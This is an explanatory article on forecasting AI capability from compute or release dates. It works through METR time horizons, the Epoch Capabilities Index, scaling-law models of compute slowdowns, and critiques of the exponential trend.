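# Forecasting AI capability from compute and inference budgets rather than release dates

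## Capability measures, compute and the forecasting problem

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. In most quantitative forecasts, the forecaster picks a measure of capability, plots past models' results on it against another variable, fits a line and extends it. That variable is usually each model's release date, but it can also be an input, especially the computation ("compute") that a developer uses to train the model or that a user lets it use on a task. A line based on release dates and one based on compute can fit past results equally well but give forecasts that differ by years.

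Any such line needs a measure of capability that works over many years, and ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. New models often reach the ceiling within months or a few years, and on a hard benchmark a weak model and a far weaker one both score zero. Two measures avoid these problems: the time horizon, from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

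### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) bases this measure on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours.

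METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. METR researcher David Rein explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take far longer than others and the team did not want the slowest to dominate the average. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

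Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

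If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, its odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour (67%) and 4 to 1 at thirty minutes (80%). At four hours they are 1 to 2 (33%). Its 80% horizon is thirty minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so the rate of decline in this example is roughly realistic.

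METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists common misreadings of the time horizon. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people; AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to someone who already knows the project. Every attempt also has a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A time horizon therefore measures capability at a particular inference budget,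 though METR does check whether the model had enough tokens.

Task length may not be a good measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, interviewing Rein, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may solve it as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, but he called the question open. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the relationship statistically on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks,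 although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic chart.

The growth rate of horizons is also better established than their level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise in the runs, and less to the software. METR had measured human times for only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.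 The doubling time could also shift if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

Strong models have meanwhile outgrown the suite, on which METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable.

### How the ECI puts different benchmarks on one scale

The ECI starts from benchmark scores that already exist. Its difficulty is that few models have taken the same tests. The solution rests on overlap: if model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both, then B's two scores indicate how much harder the second test is, which allows a comparison of A with C. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's count. The formula is again a logistic curve:

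expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, its ECI, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the observed scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

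Only differences on this scale are meaningful, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Summarizing a model's capability in one number is a tolerable simplification because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which tests work with images.

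The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score alone explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. A steady rise in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon. Neither calculation uses release dates or compute, so the forecaster can choose either as the horizontal axis.

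### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Experimental compute is the number used in developers' trials of new methods. R&D compute is the sum of the two. Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers. The inference budget is the cap on tokens, attempts, time or money for one task.

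Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) represents this algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier A on training compute C. The product AC is effective compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains a successor with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using new methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. The compute-equivalent gain of those methods, A, is 3. The successor's effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what the developer would have needed with the old methods. Training compute grew fourfold and effective compute twelvefold. In this example the new methods reduce the compute needed by two thirds at every scale, but some methods reduce it only slightly for small models and much more for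 large ones, so no single value of A is correct for them.

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's performance to the resources used in training. The best-known ones concern the model's prediction error during training. Whitfill and colleagues use the same mathematical form, a power law, for the time horizon Y:

log Y = α + γ · (log A + log C)

The constant α sets the level of the horizon. The exponent γ is an elasticity, so 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about γ%. If γ were 0.5, the twelvefold increase in the example would multiply the horizon by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. The formula contains no date, so time affects the horizon only through growth in A and C.

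### Why the past cannot choose between the date and compute

Suppose that training compute has grown at a constant rate g. Then

log C = c + g · t

where t is the date and c a constant. Log compute is now simply the date in other units, much as Fahrenheit is Celsius in other units. If the log of the horizon has followed a straight line against the date, with slope b, it has also followed a straight line against log compute, with slope b/g. The two lines pass at the same distance from every data point, so no measure of fit can prefer one to the other.

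Statisticians call this collinearity, and putting both variables into one regression does not cure it. Write

log Y = a + p · t + q · log C

and every pair of values for which p + q·g = b fits equally well. One such pair gives all the credit to the date (q = 0), another gives it all to compute (p = 0), and infinitely many others split it. Collecting more models does not help while compute keeps growing at the old pace. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers or the inference compute spent per task, is caught in the same tangle.

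The forecasts diverge when the growth rate of compute changes. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon that doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the R&D compute of one developer, OpenAI, grew at nearly the same rate over roughly the same period. Suppose that both double every seven months, a factor of about 3.3 a year, and that the best model today has a horizon of one hour. If the growth rate of compute now halves, compute will double every 14 months, a factor of about 1.8 a year.

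If compute's growth rate halves, a forecaster who extrapolates by date still expects the horizon to double every seven months. One who assumes that the horizon's growth rate is strictly proportional to that of compute expects it to double every 14 months. A third forecaster might attribute half of past growth to compute and half to better algorithms, and assume that algorithms will keep improving at the old pace whatever happens to compute. The horizon's growth rate then falls by a quarter, and its doubling time rises to about 9.3 months.

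| Months after the slowdown | Date alone (doubling in 7 months) | Mixed (9.3 months) | Strict proportionality (14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 56 | 256 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours |

The horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours, after 52 months on the first view, 69 on the second and 103 on the third. All three forecasters had identical data on the day of the slowdown, but the first and third disagree by more than four years.

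New data would settle the dispute only slowly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. The ratio between the highest and lowest forecasts doubles every 14 months, so they would take about 17 months to differ by that much. Results from several successive models could distinguish the forecasts sooner, because much of the error in horizon estimates is common to all models and doesn't affect the slope of the trend.

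Developers sometimes release small and large models together, trained with the same methods, so compute varies while the date and algorithms stay fixed. Comparing such models, as Whitfill and colleagues did within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, can already provide an estimate of γ, the return to more compute at a given moment. This comparison cannot explain why A rises from year to year, and the gap between the mixed forecast and strict proportionality depends entirely on that. Whitfill and colleagues reach strict proportionality by assuming that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so that a slowdown in compute eventually slows A as well.

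## The case for extrapolating from release dates

A forecaster who extrapolates by date does not have to explain why algorithms improve or how much of past progress came from compute. The date stands in for everything that changed between one year's models and the next, including chips, training methods, data, research staff and spending on inference. The trend can continue even if one of these slows, as long as others speed up.

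Extrapolating from release dates does not require a forecast of future compute. Suppose a forecaster knows that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, but not whether compute will grow threefold or fivefold a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow 9-fold in one case and 25-fold in the other. Extrapolating by date does not remove this uncertainty, because a change in compute growth could break the trend. Release dates are also public, whereas developers often keep training compute secret.

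Forecasts that track a single quantity can go wrong even with good data. OpenAI recently published the prediction error of 13 of its base models, which have not yet gone through later training such as reinforcement learning (RL), where a model is adjusted according to its scores on attempted tasks. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR calculates that this error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark results can improve while prediction error barely changes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has described a case in which large-scale RL brought big gains on the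 ECI and other measures with almost no change in prediction error. A forecast based on prediction error would have missed those gains, then predicted an acceleration in 2026 that the capability indices do not show.

### METR's trend from 2019 to 2026

The best-known trend based on release dates is METR's time-horizon chart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgment to dispute the chart's influence.

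For the original study of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 short tasks, most of them under a minute long. The other 104 came from HCAST, whose software tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), which had a horizon of 59 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. On that trend, if today's best model completes a task half the time, its successors will complete it 80% of the time about 14 months later.

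METR also tried fitting other curves to the 2019–2025 data. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, which eventually levels off, was of little use because its early part looks exponential and tiny changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. Jonas Moss disagreed in a February 2026 LessWrong post, arguing that METR's data cannot distinguish between different trajectories.

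In January 2026, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two suites share 155 tasks and are not independent replications, which also weakens the agreement as evidence.

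The November 2026 update added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Growth has remained roughly exponential within each version of the chart, but the latest pace is almost twice what METR first reported.

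### The precedent from other technologies

Other industries have longer records on which to compare forecasts based on dates with forecasts based on inputs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested six formulas on the cost and production histories of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. One was a generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, proposed by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The study fitted each formula to the earlier part of a technology's history and compared its predictions with the later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

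The results were so similar because production tended to grow exponentially. Wright's law can be written as

cost = B · x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B sets the level and w is an elasticity. If production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀ · e^(g·t), then

cost = B · x₀^(−w) · e^(−w·g·t)

This is Moore's law with a yearly rate of decline of w·g. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%, and production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 20% every three years, and we can't tell from cost data for that period whether production or time caused the fall. Training compute and release date are confounded in the same way.

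The study supports date-based forecasting, since Moore's law, which ignores production, predicted costs nearly as well as the best formula, Wright's law, across dozens of technologies. A real forecast with Wright's law would also need a prediction of future production. But Moore's law should do well when production grows steadily, so the near-tie gives little indication of which law to trust when that growth suddenly changes. The technologies' costs can also be measured more directly than an AI system's capability.

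### How the fitted window changes the forecast

The slope of METR's line depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. The table gives METR's doubling times for three starting years. The last two columns extend the newer suite's trends by two years from its estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth over two years | Projected horizon |
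|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 300-fold | about 1,600 hours |

The projections for late 2027 range from less than two working weeks to nearly ten working months. METR's 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time are 162 to 223 days for models since 2019 and 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. These intervals do not quite overlap, so growth since 2019 probably does not follow a single exponential. METR gives no interval for models since 2024, the window with the fewest data points.

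Forecasters have used different doubling times. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure because it better covers the years in which frontier systems have worked on research tasks. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours to account for a possibly faster recent trend.

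*METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

The November data do not show which window was best. Extending the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 by one year from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 19, 37 and 93 hours, respectively. METR's reading of 27 hours falls between the first two, but it comes from a different set of tasks. Joining it to the Opus 4.5 reading would imply a doubling time of about five months, not 3.6.

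A trend may also steepen in some fields and not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics that mostly measure programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found none on WeirdML V2, but the test had little power to detect one because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

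### Whether the method creates the exponential

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong author shash42 raised a more basic objection, that METR's procedure would produce an exponential trend almost regardless of how the models performed. shash42 used only each model's overall success rate, rather than fitting METR's curve to results on individual tasks, and assumed that success declined with task length at the same rate for every model. This method recovered the same exponential trend, which suggests that it hardly mattered which tasks a model solved.

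A METR employee replied in the comments that quite different curves also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed the exponential growth to the lengths of METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising at a fairly constant rate. If scores rise by the same number of percentage points each year, and each point multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete by the same factor, the horizon grows exponentially. Another reader estimated horizons using only tasks near each length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with more uncertainty.

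The exponential is therefore a real pattern in the results, although much of its apparent steepness comes from the choice of unit. One commenter gave the overall scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as 66%, 70% and 75%. On METR's original suite, those nine points correspond to a threefold increase in the time horizon. Either scale could work for a short extrapolation, but the raw score cannot pass 100%, and forecasts about automating long projects require the horizon in hours.

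Nguyen and Fithian tested the conversion into hours. They accept the exponential growth as an empirical result. Their objection is to METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In the simpler of their two models,

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log t)

where α is an AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share and f is a flexible curve called a spline, which can bend wherever the data require. They fitted this to four fifths of the 79 task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had tested every family. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, though by small margins for most individual AIs.

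The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which matters for the choice of window. Tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally hard for the AIs, so a small gain in ability there can produce a large jump in the horizon. The re-analysis changed the estimates most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some outside METR's confidence intervals. It barely changed the estimates for the strongest AIs. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 both start in this unstable region. On METR's original suite, the horizon doubled 5.7 times between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On Time Horizon 1.1, it doubled 6.5 times, mostly because the estimate for GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

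Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's line may therefore be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of task length. That supports extending the line by date, but it makes the line's values in hours less reliable. A forecast of 255 hours depends on difficulty continuing to rise with human time as it does within the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same relationship.

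### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check was more favorable to the trend. In it, errors in the human task times changed horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but changed doubling times by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

Such errors affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate, because a mistake common to all the tasks multiplies every horizon by the same number. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If the doubling time is 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time changes a two-year projection by a factor of about 1.5. Starting the fit in 2023 instead of 2019 changes the same projection by a factor of 3.6, so the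 choice of window is the larger source of uncertainty.

An error that grows with task length would be an exception. For example, if METR assigned its longest tasks to unusually fast workers, those tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Too few hard tasks

METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which successes give way to failures, which requires enough tasks on both sides of that length. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and shash42 found only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but failed all six lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects Anthropic had avoided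 training that skill for safety reasons. Because the task descriptions are public, a developer could also raise its models' horizons by training on similar tasks. A co-author of the original study replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the measure's main limitations.

The shortage worsened as models approached the suite's upper limit. By early 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. According to Cotra, the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. With so few failures, the results could rule out a short horizon much more easily than a very long one.

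METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less and that it would have to build new ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Raising a suite's limit from 8 hours to 32 makes room for two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

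### How far the trend extends beyond METR's tasks

METR is cautious about applying the trend to other work. It found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Models also did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. In a study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The chart is also an incomplete record of the most capable models, because METR can't test every release and often publishes a result well after a model comes out.

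In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. They also cite a broader study of labor-market tasks that had a similar result.

The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment, and models did noticeably worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers, and nobody yet has a comparable series for tasks that require judgment.

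Evidence from inside AI companies raises a stronger doubt about benchmark-based horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare these horizons with the tasks that AI completes in the companies' own work, at an 80% success rate. For September 1, 2026, the benchmark trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's.

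If that gap were constant, date-based forecasts would still work once shifted later by about two years, the time needed to grow 133-fold at a doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so real work may follow a slower trend. Four months is a short time to measure growth, however, and critics of the essay have questioned Naam's choice to infer the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's direct measurements.

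## The case for forecasting from training compute

Forecasting from training compute lets a forecaster estimate what would happen if developers' spending on chips slowed, which extrapolating by date does not. With the same methods, a larger training run produces a better model, and developers can test this by measuring the gain on small models before paying for a large one. If the effect holds at larger scales, a forecaster who sees a slowdown coming in developers' spending plans can lower the capability forecast years before the slowdown appears in a chart of release dates.

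In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues turned this idea into the model behind the strict-proportionality forecast, in which the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model assumes that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute AC:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. If γ is again the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, then

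growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. Developers buy training compute C, but algorithmic efficiency A needs an explanation of its own. Whitfill and colleagues borrow one from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 modeled economic growth as the product of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experimental compute, and both λ and β are positive. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ. Each improvement also makes the next percentage gain harder to find, at a rate that depends on β.

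Suppose E grows at a constant rate. If A is growing slowly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and progress speeds up. If A is growing quickly, A^β pulls ahead and progress slows. The growth of A settles where the two rise at the same rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

This is the steady state. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total, and the first growth equation becomes

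growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of R&D compute

The multiplier γ · (1 + λ/β) is constant, which gives the proportionality. Its value can come from two directions. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together give a multiplier of about 0.89. OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which gives a multiplier close to 1. The forecasts use the second route and never need γ, λ or β separately:

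future horizon growth = future compute growth · (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

The compute figures behind that ratio are rough. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending figures from its tax filings and from Epoch AI, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

### The assumptions behind proportionality

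The research equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so in the model a laboratory that doubled its staff but not its chips would not progress any faster. Leaving researchers out rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress sustains itself without more hardware. They describe this assumption as contestable and say the model is accurate only until such a feedback loop begins.

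An appendix adds human researchers as a second input, with estimated weights of 0.67 for labor and 0.33 for experimental compute, and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. By its rough calculation, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute doubling every seven months, the same parameters give 42%. If compute stopped growing altogether, staff growth alone would sustain horizon growth at about a sixth of its earlier pace, whereas in the main model it would fade toward zero. The correction is small because human staff grow much more slowly than compute. The appendix does not model AI researchers, whose numbers might grow far faster.

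The assumption that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute also matters. Suppose a developer spends a tenth of its R&D compute on training, the figure that Whitfill and colleagues use elsewhere in their appendices, and raises that to a fifth without increasing the total. Training compute doubles and experimental compute falls by 11%. With their parameters, effective compute eventually reaches about 1.8 times what it would have been, and the horizon becomes about 30% longer. The proportional formula would predict no change. A developer can make such a shift only a few times before it runs out of experiments to cut, but it could hide the first year or so of a slowdown.

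A's growth rate takes time to reach its steady state. Near the steady state, the research equation implies that the remaining gap halves in a period equal to the doubling time of experimental compute divided by λ. If λ is 1 and compute doubles every seven months, the gap halves every seven months, which fits the published statement that convergence takes months. If the doubling time then slows to 14 months, the gap halves every 14 months, so algorithms keep improving at roughly the old pace for a while. If λ and β are both 1, this lag brings later milestones forward by about half a year compared with the published method, which applies the slower pace immediately. The method also ignores the months between buying chips and releasing a model, which postpone the slowdown further.

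Finally, the model holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from past trends. If the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, and the rest of the model holds, γ must have been constant too. Only power laws have constant elasticity, so F must be a power law. But the horizon's growth rate has since changed. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, about half the seven months on which the inference depended. Unless the growth rate of compute also doubled, at least one of γ, the shares of compute and the pace of algorithmic progress has changed. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending, which would mean the fast growth came from a one-time reallocation of the kind described above.

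### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models with the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when their horizons are plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. Better algorithms should raise the line without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

They had few direct measurements of these models' horizons. For Llama they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They estimated the other horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. The resulting 30 data points were grouped by model family and benchmark. The regression fitted a separate level for each group but a single slope for all of them. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups.

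The points flattened at the top, where extra compute helped less than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text. The 8-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on about 50 times as much text per parameter as the 405-billion-parameter model, which made its use of compute less efficient. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues estimated each model's training loss with a standard scaling law, then calculated the least compute that could have reached the same loss. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

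The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute. It supports a constant γ, but so do many other theories, and the test provides little evidence about the research equation, on which the proportionality depends. The sample is also small, with only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their similar slopes are some evidence against large scale-dependent improvements, which would make newer families' lines steeper, but both families come from the same period. The authors do not consider the evidence decisive.

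Some of the flattening remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the elasticity to change with compute, R² rose again, to 0.972, and the estimated elasticity fell as compute increased. With such concave returns, each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. A doubling takes 4.6 times as much effective compute at an elasticity of 0.454 and ten times as much at 0.3.

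### One month in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterward.

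The model then projects a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. The projected delay is seven years for the same horizon at 80% reliability, but only two years for a one-week horizon at 50%.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and both double every seven months for 28 months, then every 20 months, which is roughly the pace that the published delays imply.

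| Milestone | Months away on old trend | Months away with slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) at 50% | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| One month (167 hours) at 50% | 45 | 76 | 31 |
| One week at 80% | 47 | 81 | 34 |
| One month at 80% | 61 | 122 | 61 |

Each doubling after the slowdown takes 13 months longer than before. When the slowdown begins, the 50% horizon has reached 32 hours and needs only a third of a doubling more to reach a week. The 80% horizon is still at 6.4 hours and needs almost five more doublings to reach a month, so its delay is about 15 times longer.

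Concave returns lengthen these delays because the doublings that need the most compute then fall in the years when compute is growing slowly. In the version with a falling elasticity, the one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delays as a minimum if returns are concave and a maximum if returns increase with scale.

The forecast dates are already outdated. METR measured a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, which is 2.6 doublings short of one month. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2028, around the time the projected slowdown begins. Even if it had started doubling only every 20 months that November, it would reach a month in the spring of 2031. The comparison is loose because METR's newer tasks differ from those the forecast was based on, but that alone probably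 doesn't explain a two-year gap. The proportionality might still hold, because a forecast can start from the wrong pace and still correctly predict the effect of a slowdown. Testing it requires an actual slowdown in compute.

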